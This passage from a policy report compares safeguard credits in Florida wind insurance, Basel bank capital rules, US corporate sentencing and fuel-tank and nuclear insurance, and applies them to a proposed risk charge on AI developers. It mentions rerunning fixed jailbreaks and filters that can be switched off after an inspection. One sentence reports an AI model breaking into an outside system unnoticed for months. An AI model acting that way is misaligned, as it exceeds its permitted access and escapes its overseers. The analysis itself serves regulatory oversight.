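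In winds of 75 to 95 miles per hour, houses with hurricane-rated shutters or glass lost more than houses with less protection or none. The engineers could think of no physical reason for this and suspected that the houses differed in location or construction. Houses with the rated protection had lower losses only in winds above about 120 miles per hour. Apartment buildings with protected openings had lower losses starting at about 100 miles per hour.

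The insurers' records of these features came from the same unreliable inspection forms. If many houses listed as having shutters had some unprotected windows, the data would understate the benefit of full shutters, although this wouldn't explain why the listed houses did worse. A regulator that grants false credits also damages the records it would need to correct those credits. The engineers compared their updated model with the claims only late in the project, and recommended more work before insurers used the new figures.

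Even an accurate discount may not make anyone safer. A homeowner with a hip roof should pay less, but hardly anyone will rebuild a gable roof to save on insurance. Florida has spent more than $300 million on grants for home improvements in the last few years. But speakers at a state insurance conference said that too many homeowners and builders saw no return from stronger construction, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Needs Much More Wind Mitigation Efforts. Researchers Have Some Bold Ideas* (2026). The building code has probably done more, because it requires stronger construction whether or not the owner wants a discount. After Hurricane Ian, an insurance industry institute examined 455 houses built to the modern code and found no structural damage.

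### What is as easy to inspect at an AI developer

Florida's inspectors often got the credits wrong even though they only had to identify straps, nails and shutters. A few AI safeguards are about as easy to check. An inspector could try to open an outside website from a test environment, send a known harmful request through every service that offers the model, or try to copy a dummy file of model weights without a second person's approval. The inspector could also rerun jailbreaks the developer says it has fixed.

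These checks show that a safeguard is present, but they are much weaker evidence of its strength. Engineers can estimate a roof's strength using laboratory tests of how much force pulls out a nail, and those results stay valid much longer than a red team's. A developer can also change a filter minutes after the inspector leaves, so a photograph or a yearly visit would prove little. The regulator would need automated checks that run at unpredictable times all year, and auditors with enough access to confirm that the tested system is the one customers use. It should choose the auditors itself, as with red teams.

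Florida's rule about the weakest opening would also work well for AI developers. Suppose a developer filters requests on its website and app but leaves the filter off for a few business customers. The filter might still cover 99% of all requests, but an attacker needs only one of those customers' accounts. The regulator should base the credit on the least protected route to the model and give no credit for a route it can't inspect.

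## Banks: capital relief for internal controls

Florida's regulators at least controlled the table of discounts, whereas international bank supervisors let large banks build the models that set their own capital charges, including the credit for their internal controls. The supervisors decided to withdraw this option about ten years later.

The charge took the form of capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Owners expect a higher return than lenders do, so capital costs a bank more than borrowing. If the difference is 8 percentage points, every €100 million of required capital costs the bank an extra €8 million a year. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, published the Basel II rules, which for the first time required banks to hold separate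 capital for operational risk. This includes fraud, system failures, mistakes and lawsuits.

A bank could set this capital at 15% of its gross income, or at 12% to 18% depending on the type of business. With its supervisor's approval, it could use its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). In the US, the largest and most international banks had to use the AMA, according to bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital*. EU law let a bank go back to a simpler method only if it satisfied its supervisor that, among other things, it wasn't trying to reduce its capital. An AI regulator that offered both a standard credit and a credit based on developers' own models would need a similar rule, or developers would switch to whichever credit was larger.

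### How a bank calculated its own charge

The model had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of a year's losses, the total that a bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. Basel II required four ingredients:

- the bank's own past losses
- losses at other banks
- scenarios, in which managers and experts estimate the chance and cost of disasters that may never have happened
- control factors, such as audit findings, system downtime, staff turnover and managers' ratings of their own controls

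Most banks estimated the number of losses and their size separately, then combined the two. A simplified version shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose a bank has *N* losses a year above €1 million, and the chance that one of them exceeds *x* million euros is *x* to the power −*a*. A smaller *a* means that huge losses are more common. The loss that the bank should expect to exceed once in 1,000 years is:

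*L* = (1,000 × *N*)^(1/*a*) million euros

The 99.9th percentile of the year's total is somewhat higher, because it includes the year's other losses.

| | *N* | *a* | Once-in-1,000-years loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 1.5 | €464 million |
| Better controls halve the number of losses | 5 | 1.5 | €292 million |
| Same controls, but huge losses are slightly more common | 10 | 1.4 | €720 million |

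Halving the number of losses would earn a credit of 37%, if the controls stop large losses as often as small ones. But the small change in *a* matters more, and the bank can't measure *a* nearly that precisely. Five years of records would contain about 50 losses. With that many, an estimate of 1.5 for *a* has a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 1.9, which puts the answer anywhere from €130 million to €4.3 billion.

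Real banks had more data, but little about the losses that mattered most. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 30% of that total. Most of the data ended in 2007 or early 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis. In 2014 Bank of America agreed to a $16.65 billion settlement over mortgage securities, about €12.5 billion at the time, or roughly 70% of those 20 losses combined.

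### How better control scores reduced capital

Suppose a bank's losses and scenarios produce a capital requirement of €1 billion. A scorecard for the bank's controls can raise or lower this by up to 20%. Managers raise their rating of the controls from "adequate" to "good", which lowers the requirement by 10%. The bank now needs €100 million less capital and saves €8 million a year. It may have improved its controls, but it has no data to show why the reduction should be 10% instead of 3% or 30%.

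Basel II required a bank to justify each factor as a meaningful driver of risk, explain how much weight it gave the factor, count changes that increased risk as well as improvements, and submit the method to independent review. Over time, the bank also had to compare the results with its actual losses.

Supervisors asked 42 banks that used the AMA, or were serious candidates for it, how they had applied these rules. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) gives their answers:

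| Use of control factors | Banks, out of 42 |
| --- | --- |
| Managing risk | 42 |
| Indirect input to the capital estimate | 29 |
| Adjusting the capital assigned to each business line | 7 |
| Direct input to the model | 3 |
| Adjusting the bank's total capital afterward | 3 |

At most six banks reported using control factors in a way that directly changed their total capital. Yet elsewhere in the survey, ten banks reported that control factors contributed directly to that total, with a median share of 11%. That share doesn't show whether the factors raised or lowered the requirement.

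At most banks, controls affected capital indirectly, often through the scenarios. A manager who thought the bank's controls had improved might decide that a rogue trader would cause a huge loss once in 200 years instead of once in 50. The new guess went into the model with all the others, and nobody could tell afterward how much of the result came from the controls. Scenarios supplied a median of 55% of capital at the banks that used them directly. Only 14 of the 42 banks said they explicitly addressed motivational bias, the tendency of people with an interest in the result to skew their estimates.

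The checks were also weak. Eleven banks had no internal or external audit of their control factors, and only 15 compared the factors with other data, such as losses. Even that comparison can mislead, because a bank may have few losses because of luck rather than good controls. The Basel Committee had found in 2006 that few banks could substantiate the effect of control factors on capital, and doing so was still a challenge in 2008.

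The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of new guidelines, responded by telling banks to limit the size of these adjustments in either direction. Supervisors would look harder at larger adjustments, and banks would compare the direction and size of the adjustments with later losses. But each bank would set its own limit. An AI developer allowed to do the same would presumably choose a limit so high that it never applied.

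### The 20% limit on relief for insurance

The Committee was stricter about insurance, which could reduce a bank's operational risk capital by at most 20%. This ceiling covered all the relief a bank could get from insurance, whereas the ceiling at fuel depots applies to the claimed reliability of a single layer.

Basel II also attached conditions to the credit for insurance. The insurer had to be a third party rated at least A for its ability to pay claims, and the policy had to match the risks in the bank's model. The bank had to reduce the credit over a policy's last year and could claim nothing for the last 90 days. This is a useful precedent for crediting safeguards that expire. Supervisors still needed more guidance on how to apply the rules, which the Basel Committee's *Recognising the risk-mitigating impact of insurance in operational risk modelling* (2010) provided.

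In 2006 supervisors found that a few banks seemed to think they could claim the maximum 20% without much justification. By 2008 most banks claimed nothing, and the heavier users in Europe and North America claimed about 5%. Among banks that had received any insurance payments, the typical bank had recovered 3.1% of the value of its losses. Insurance against rare disasters could be worth more than these recoveries indicate, but a bank would have needed a good argument to claim 20%.

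Basel II set no numerical limit on capital relief for internal control factors, even though they are much harder to verify than insurance. A control score is an opinion, whereas an insurance policy states what it covers and how much the insurer will pay.

### How much the results varied

In the 2008 exercise, the typical AMA bank held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with 12.8% at other banks. The middle half of AMA banks ranged from 8.4% to 13.8%. For a bank with €10 billion of gross income, that range is €840 million to €1.38 billion of capital.

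AMA banks also had more large losses for their size. The typical AMA bank held €16.9 million of capital for each loss of €100,000 or more that it suffered in a year, while the typical bank on a simpler method held €28.9 million. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models understated risk. The AMA banks were generally larger and more complex, and may have recorded their losses more completely. The Basel Committee also didn't adjust for differences in the banks' business risks or controls.

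Some of the variation clearly came from choices that had little to do with risk. When a customer sued, seven banks counted the loss in their models as soon as they discovered the problem, eleven when they set money aside, and five only when they settled. Four left legal losses out. Banks also divided their risks into categories in very different ways, and the Basel Committee suspected that this reflected modelers' preferences as much as real differences in risk.

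Before granting any credits, an AI regulator could measure this problem by giving every developer the same fictional AI system and safeguards and asking each to calculate how much the safeguards reduce risk. If the answers ranged from 30% to 95%, the regulator would know that a developer's choice of method could affect its credit more than its safeguards do.

In *Operational Risk* (2011), the final version of the guidelines, the Basel Committee still expected banks' methods to converge over time. Less than five years later, its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the AMA because its complexity and the wide range of models had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios.

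### The replacement formula

The Committee published the final version of the new charge in December 2017. It starts with a business indicator, built mainly from a bank's interest, fee and trading income over three years. The size component *B* is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A multiplier *M* then adjusts for the bank's own losses:

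capital = *B* × *M*

*M* = ln(*e* − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses ÷ *B*)^0.8)

The average covers the past ten years. Banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less normally use a multiplier of 1.

Take a bank with an indicator of €10 billion. *B* is €120 million plus €1.35 billion, or €1.47 billion. The charge then depends on its losses:

| Average yearly losses | Multiplier | Required capital |
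| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €49 million | 0.83 | €1.22 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €196 million | 1.24 | €1.82 billion |

National regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank, which makes the charge depend on size alone. Australia and the EU chose this option, and the new charge has applied in the EU since January 2025. Japan and Canada let past losses affect the charge. Britain's bank supervisor, the PRA, consulted on its version in 2022, and the UK rules are due to take effect in January 2027 with the multiplier fixed at 1. US regulators proposed a version in 2023 in which losses could raise the charge but not lower it. No version is in force there yet.

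### What banks lose under the simpler charge

The new charge is much harder to game. Auditors can check a bank's income against its accounts and trace most losses to an entry in its ledger, and no supervisor has to decide what a control score is worth. A bank can still delay settling a lawsuit, or classify a fraudulent loan as an ordinary bad loan so that it doesn't count as an operational loss.

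But better controls reduce a bank's required capital very little until years of lower losses have built up. The European Banking Federation's *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative* (2016) noted that the proposal relied on internal losses, only one component of the AMA, to make the charge sensitive to risk. Suppose the bank in the example averages €98 million in losses a year and then buys controls that halve them. After a year, its ten-year average has fallen by only 5% and its required capital by about €22 million, which saves it less than €2 million a year. The full reduction of €250 million takes ten years, and there is no reduction where the multiplier is fixed at 1.

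The formula is just as slow to reflect improvements in controls. A single loss of €1 billion would raise this bank's required capital by about €360 million for ten years, even if the bank fixed the weakness that caused it the next day. Basel II had included control factors so that capital would reflect such improvements sooner.

Banks can probably tolerate this. A bank bears most of its operational losses, so the controls in the example save it €49 million a year whatever happens to its capital requirement. Supervisors can also inspect a bank's controls and demand more capital if they find the controls poor. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so it would have much less reason to pay for safeguards that don't reduce its charge.

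The AMA also left behind useful loss data. The Basel Committee found that banks had made considerable progress in collecting it since 2002, and the new formula needs ten years of it. Credits for AI safeguards might be worth offering even if the regulator later replaced them with something simpler, partly because developers would have to supply test results to get them.

### Why the loss formula would fail for AI catastrophes

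No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the charge is meant to cover. If a regulator copied the bank formula, every developer would have average losses of zero and so a multiplier of 0.54. Even a developer with no safeguards would get the 46% discount. The first catastrophe would raise one developer's multiplier, but by then the harm would be done and the developer might be bankrupt.

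The formula also assumes that ordinary losses can help estimate extraordinary ones. It multiplies average losses by 15 to get an amount comparable with the capital a bank needs for a very bad year. Supervisors had data on millions of bank losses to help them choose such a number, but nobody has the data to estimate how many small incidents of AI misuse correspond to one engineered pandemic.

Charging developers for near misses instead would also give them a reason not to search their records, since each incident they reported would raise the charge. A bank's loss usually leaves a trace in its accounts, but an AI model can break into an outside system without its developer noticing, as Anthropic's did for months. A regulator could reduce the incentive not to search by charging much more for incidents that outsiders discover than for those a developer reports itself.

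### Abandoning credits altogether

The EU's version suggests another option: charging AI developers by size, with no credit for safeguards. The regulator could measure size by revenue, number of users or training computing power. It would not need red teams or expert surveys to set the charge, and developers would have nothing to gain from safeguards that exist only on paper.

Giving no credit can be better than giving a bad one. In the first invented example, the paper safeguard gained society nothing on balance and cost the government $40 million in revenue. Without credits, the developer would have no reason to buy it, and the government would keep the money.

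However, a charge without credits also gives up the $10 million net benefit of the working safeguard in that example. The regulator could require that safeguard by law, much as bank supervisors require certain controls. This works for safeguards that the regulator can already describe in a rule, but it gives developers no financial reason to invent better ones. This matters more in AI than in banking because existing AI safeguards are new and often fail.

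## US corporate sentencing: credit for compliance programs

US courts decide whether to credit a company's controls after a crime, whereas banks claimed credit for theirs before anything had gone wrong. Under federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, even if it tried to prevent them. Since November 1991, sentencing guidelines have let a convicted company pay a smaller fine if it had an effective compliance program, meaning rules, training, monitoring and reporting lines meant to prevent and detect crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the judicial agency that writes the guidelines, hoped to give companies a strong financial reason to police themselves.

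### How the score sets the fine

The current rules are in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). The judge starts with a base fine, the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points for every company. The score rises if managers took part, or if the company has a record of similar misconduct, violated a court order or obstructed justice. It falls by three points for an effective compliance program and by up to five for reporting the crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility.

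The score determines the recommended range:

lowest fine = base fine × score ÷ 5

highest fine = 2 × lowest fine

This holds for scores from 1 to 10, and higher scores count as 10. At zero or below, the range is 5% to 20% of the base fine.

Suppose a company gained $20 million from a fraud, and this is the base fine:

| Other facts | Range without program credit | Range with program credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
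| None | $20–40 million (5 points) | $8–16 million (2 points) |
| The company cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | $12–24 million (3 points) | $1–4 million (0 points) |
| A sales manager at a company with 50 or more employees took part | $28–56 million (7 points) | $16–32 million (4 points) |

The three points are worth about the same in each case, $11 million to $12 million at the bottom of the range and $20 million to $24 million at the top. A program earns the same three points whether it stops nine frauds in ten or barely qualifies. One that falls just short earns none, although the judge can consider partial compliance when choosing a fine within the range. A risk charge needs a finer scale, because *c* is supposed to match the reduction in risk.

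### What counts as effective

The guidelines set a general standard and seven minimum requirements. The program must be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct", and the company must promote a culture of obeying the law. At a minimum, it must:

- set standards and procedures
- have a board that oversees the program, a senior executive responsible for it, and a person who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board
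- try to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority
- train its staff
- monitor and audit, evaluate the program periodically, and let staff report suspicions without fear of retaliation
- reward compliance and discipline violations
- respond to any crime it detects and prevent a repeat

It must also reassess its risks periodically. Small companies can meet these requirements less formally, for example by training staff in ordinary meetings.

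A company could satisfy much of this list with an organization chart, a training log and a hotline number. Only the general standard concerns results, and under it a program can still count as effective even if it failed to prevent or detect the crime that led to the conviction.

A company loses the credit for its compliance program if it unreasonably delays reporting an offense after learning of it, though it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. It also normally loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. If the person involved was a less senior manager with substantial authority, or a senior manager at a company with fewer than 200 employees, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

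Since 2010 a company has been exempt from these rules on managers' involvement if the head of its compliance program reports directly to the board, the program found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported it promptly, and nobody running the program was involved. An AI regulator could similarly deny credit to a developer whose executives overrode a safeguard, unless the developer found the problem through its own monitoring and promptly told the regulator.

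### Eleven credits in thirty years

Courts have hardly ever granted the three points. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviews the Commission's records for fiscal years 1992 to 2021 and finds that 11 of 4,946 convicted organizations received the credit. Because the rules for calculating fines exclude most environmental crimes and some others, it is fairer to count only the 2,421 organizations whose fines courts calculated under those rules. About 0.5% of them received the credit.

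Six of the 11 organizations had fewer than 50 employees. Seven also received extra points because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. None had reported the crime to the authorities in time to earn the separate credit for self-reporting. Grilli and colleagues could not explain how the programs had met the requirements, because the court reports did not fully describe the programs. After 30 years, the Commission therefore had almost no record of what a judge considers an effective program.

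The share of sentenced organizations found to have an effective compliance program has not clearly risen. In fiscal year 2025, courts applied the fine rules to 36 organizations and found that one had an effective program, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

### Why convicted companies are a poor sample

These figures don't show that compliance programs fail, because they cover only convicted companies. Companies whose programs work may never commit a crime. Prosecutors also consider a company's program when they decide whether to bring charges, as the Justice Department announced in 1999. A company with a good program may get an agreement that avoids a conviction, and the Commission doesn't collect data on those agreements.

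Suppose 2,000 companies have working compliance programs and 8,000 don't. Each year the authorities discover a crime at 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second, so 10 companies with working programs and 160 without them come under investigation. If prosecutors decline to charge nine of the 10 and half of the 160, and convict the rest, they convict one company with a working program and 80 without. Only 1.2% of the convicted companies had a working program, even though a fifth of all companies had one and it cut crime by three quarters. But that share could be just as low if most programs were useless and judges recognized this.

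The Commission's more encouraging figure has the same problem. Grilli and colleagues report that 89.6% of convicted organizations had no compliance program, and suggest that this may have contributed to their prosecution. But 70% of convicted organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms presumably rarely have formal programs whether or not they break the law. It would be more useful to compare convicted organizations with similar ones that were never convicted.

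An AI regulator that studied only developers with serious incidents would make the same mistake. It should also test the safeguards of developers that have reported no incidents, because some of those developers may have been lucky.

### The Justice Department's three questions

Prosecutors judge far more compliance programs than sentencing courts do. Their guidance, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), sets out three questions: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and gives it enough resources and authority to work, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors assess the program both as it was at the time of the crime and as it is when they decide whether to bring charges.

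The guidance tells prosecutors to look for several kinds of evidence:

| Question | Easy to produce | Harder to fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | A code of conduct and a list of risks | Changes to the program after earlier misconduct |
| Resources and authority | A compliance officer with a senior title | Deals that the company stopped or changed because of compliance concerns |
| Results | A hotline and records of completed training | Tests that follow a hotline report from start to finish, and an explanation of why controls missed the crime |

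Prosecutors also compare the technology and resources a company uses to find business with those it uses to detect misconduct. They ask whether the company has learned from its own misconduct and from misconduct at similar companies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thinks this question could cause trouble for companies that ignore known risks.

The evidence in the last column is useful because it usually reflects a decision that cost the company money. A company that stopped a profitable deal, for example, probably gave its compliance staff real authority. A regulator could ask AI developers for examples of releases they delayed or customers they turned away on safety grounds. A developer might stage a minor delay to earn credit, and one with a very safe product might have no reason to delay a release. Even so, a developer that could not name any example over several years would deserve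 closer inspection.

The three questions help a prosecutor choose among a few outcomes, such as charging the company, making an agreement or dropping the case. They do not produce a number, so a regulator could not use them to determine whether a safeguard removes 30% or 60% of the risk.

### The policy in 2026

The Justice Department now offers its largest reward for self-reporting. On March 10, 2026, it adopted a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. It will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply (U.S. Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*). This was still the latest version in August, when White & Case (2026) reviewed it.

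A compliance program still matters, because the company has to fix what went wrong. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the Justice Department expects the company to find the root cause, discipline staff and put an effective program in place. But the company can build much of that program after the crime, whereas the sentencing guidelines give credit only for a program that existed when the crime occurred. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) adds that the department won't impose an outside monitor on companies that report themselves and cooperate fully. This makes reporting more attractive, but no monitor will check whether the new program still works a year later.

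The sentencing credit remains alongside this policy and may now be worth more. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised the base fines in its table for offenses committed on or after November 1, 2026. At one of the higher levels, the base fine rises from $20 million to $25 million, so the same three points save 25% more.

### The argument that credit produces cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made the best-known case against such credits in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Krawiec argued that courts and regulators can't easily tell an effective program from an imitation. If both reduce a company's liability, the company will tend to buy the imitation, which is cheaper and doesn't interfere with profitable misconduct. The lawyers and consultants who design programs also benefit when the law rewards having one. Krawiec found little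 evidence that these programs deterred misconduct, and predicted that companies would commit more crime because they expected smaller penalties and would waste money on programs that did little.

If judges granted the three points to only 11 organizations, few companies can have used a cosmetic program to get a lower sentence, which weakens one part of this argument. Krawiec's concern applies better to decisions about whether to bring charges, which affect more companies and are harder for outsiders to examine.

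In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), Hui Chen, who had been the Justice Department's first compliance expert, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School found that many companies measured the activity of their compliance programs instead of the effect. A company might report that 95% of its staff had completed a course on bribery without checking whether they could recognize a bribe or behaved differently afterward. Chen and Soltes wanted companies to decide what each part of a program was supposed to achieve, then measure whether it did. Safety engineers see the same weakness in paper safety cases. For an AI developer, hours of red-teaming or the number of blocked requests would measure activity, while the time an attacker needs to get through would be closer to a measure of effect.

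Some evidence favors compliance programs. An advisory group to the Commission concluded in 2003 that the guidelines had succeeded in encouraging companies to set them up. That shows that companies respond to the incentive, but cosmetic programs would count toward that success too. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) provides better evidence, drawn from records of companies' internal hotlines. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. This suggests that hotlines help managers fix problems early, though companies that listen to their staff may also be better run in other ways.

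The finding also shows why a regulator should be careful with simple counts, such as the number of internal reports. A company that wanted to look safe might try to reduce that number, even though a high one can be a good sign. But if the regulator gave credit for each report, the company could encourage staff to file trivial ones.

### Judging a safeguard before it fails

A sentencing judge knows that a crime happened, how it happened and often who ignored the warnings. A regulator setting a risk charge has to decide what a safeguard is worth before knowing any of this. The crime alone gives the judge much better evidence than the regulator has, even before the judge looks at any documents. Suppose half of all compliance programs work and leave a 1% yearly chance of a serious crime, while the other half are cosmetic and leave a 4% chance. After a crime, the probability that the company had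 a working program falls from 50% to 20%. After a year without a crime, it rises only to about 51%.

The timing also changes how much a company gains from a cosmetic program. In the first row of the fine table, the credit is worth about $18 million at the middle of the range, but only if a court convicts the company. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the credit's expected value is $180,000 a year. That is little reason to build a program, real or cosmetic, although avoiding a conviction may be worth far more. The paper safeguard in the first invented example saves an AI developer $40 million every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. A risk charge therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to add safeguards, and that reason is equally strong whether the safeguards work or merely look convincing.

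A regulator can examine smaller failures as a court would, although waiting for a failure would not solve this problem for catastrophic risks. After each serious incident, it could check whether the safeguard had operated as the developer described, and reclaim past credits if the developer had never put it into practice.

The repayment would have to be large, because the paper safeguard earns the developer a net $38 million a year. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the repayment would have to be at least $380 million, more than nine years of credit, to remove the profit. If unannounced inspections raised the chance to 25%, $152 million, slightly less than four years of credit, would be enough.

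## Insurers that price safeguards: fuel tanks, reactors and a proposed AI mutual

An insurer that gives too large a discount for a safeguard collects too little in premiums and still has to pay the claims, whereas a judge who credits a worthless compliance program or a supervisor who accepts a bank's inflated control score loses no money. If the risk of loss makes insurers careful, a government could require AI developers to buy insurance and let the insurers decide what their safeguards are worth. That risk is not always enough, since Florida's home insurers paid for false credits for years. Underground fuel tanks provide a better test, because one state switched to private insurance while its neighbors did not.

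### Michigan's switch to private insurance

Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks were bare steel, which corrodes and lets fuel leak into groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required gas stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for a cleanup, through either private insurance or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. Owners in such programs typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on gasoline covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

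*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. Where a state fund existed, it was so cheap that nearly every owner used it. The comparison is therefore not distorted by careful owners choosing one kind of insurance and careless owners the other.

Private insurers based their premiums mainly on a tank's age, material, construction and leak history. In 1997, three of them charged these yearly premiums for typical three-tank systems:

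| System | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997, fiberglass tanks | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991, coated steel tanks | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985, bare steel tanks with corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975, bare steel tanks without it | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

These discounts were estimates, and the insurers disagreed about them. Replacing the 1985 system with the 1997 one would have cut the premium by 61% at insurer A and 45% at insurer B. Insurer C charged the same for fiberglass as for coated steel.

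Even so, the savings were large enough to affect what owners bought. At the insurer Zurich's 2004 rates, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, and cost at most $3,000 more than a single-walled one. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks saved about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, which cost roughly $2,700 in financing and other expenses. In Illinois, where the fee was flat, the same owner would have saved nothing by replacing them early.

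### How far the leaks fell

The table shows the yearly number of facilities with a reported leak, per 100 facilities, including those that had closed:

| | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion or close them. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. That extra drop equals 23% of Michigan's original rate, or about 400 leaks a year. Yin and colleagues estimate that it amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

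Those figures depend on comparing the declines in absolute terms. Michigan started with more leaks, so comparing percentages is at least as reasonable. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5. The actual rate was 27% lower than that, which is still a large effect and implies roughly 2,000 avoided leaks and savings of $250 million.

Owners in Michigan seem to have responded in two ways, each explaining about half of the difference from Illinois. Some closed their worst facilities. The overall rate of closure was nearly the same in both states, but the facilities that closed in Michigan had been much more likely to leak. Others kept operating and got rid of old tanks. At facilities that stayed open throughout, the number of tanks fell by 16% in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois. The number over 20 years old stayed level in Michigan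 but rose by 31% in Illinois.

The study has several weak points. Only one state changed its policy, so anything else that happened in Michigan after 1995 could have contributed to the result. Michigan also had the oldest tanks, so it perhaps had the most to gain from the federal deadline. Installation dates were missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, which makes the evidence on old tanks less reliable than the counts of leaks. Zurich raised an owner's premium by 10% to 20% after a leak, so owners in Michigan had one more reason than owners elsewhere to hide leaks. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground when an owner removed a tank. They would like someone to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

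The study's more important limit for a risk charge is that Michigan switched from a flat fee to a graded one at the same time as it replaced a public fund with private insurers. Illinois could have charged more for old steel tanks, but nobody knows whether that would have worked as well. The study is good evidence that tank owners respond to a price that depends on safeguards, but much weaker evidence that insurers set such prices better than a government would.

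One clear advantage of private insurers was their willingness to refuse coverage. The state funds were supposed to cover only owners who met the technical standards, but a federal official told Yin and colleagues that fund administrators sometimes paid owners who hadn't, partly because they wanted the leaks cleaned up. Commercial insurers often wouldn't cover tanks that didn't meet the standards.

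A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), adds that a fine after a leak does little to deter a small firm that can go bankrupt instead of paying. A fine would likewise do little to deter an AI developer from risking a catastrophe it could not pay for. But fuel tanks leaked often enough, at six or seven leaks a year per 100 facilities, that an insurer with a few thousand customers could soon see whether its discounts were right.

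### How insurers rate a reactor

Nuclear insurers lack that kind of feedback. US law requires nuclear power plants to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, now $500 million per site. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), provides it.

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, describes how the nuclear insurance pool, ANI, sets premiums. ANI contributed much of this material. The pool has had too few losses to set premiums statistically, so it relies mainly on its underwriters' judgment. They start with the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment. Then they compare its operating history with that of all the other reactors the pool insures, looking at factors such as radiation releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events. Based on this comparison,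 they apply a credit or an extra charge, known as an engineering rating factor.

According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, the pool's own engineers inspect plants to get information for underwriting and rating, and also recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller. Their inspections are separate from those by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This avoids Florida's mistake because the inspectors work for the party that pays if the credit is wrong.

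The credit can't be worth much money, though. Size and location typically affect the premium most, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. Even a 100% credit would save the owner only that much a year, which would not pay for a major safety system. The insurers probably have more influence through their inspections, and because a plant can't operate without coverage, than through the discount.

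Claims history is more useful for correcting total premiums than for correcting each plant's share. After years with few claims, ANI refunds up to 75% of what plants have paid, but it bases refunds on the whole industry's losses, so a plant whose credit was too generous gets one too. Comparing reactors with one another also wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the pool about $71 million, but the pool raised its prices only modestly.

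Plant owners share the cost of damage above $500 million. Each would have to pay up to about $158 million for every reactor it owns, no matter whose reactor failed, for a total of about $15 billion. In a $10 billion accident, ANI would pay 5% and the owners would pay $100 million per reactor. Owners would owe the same amount per reactor however safely they ran their plants, so most of the money in the system comes with no discount for safety. But this gives every owner a strong interest in how the others run their plants.

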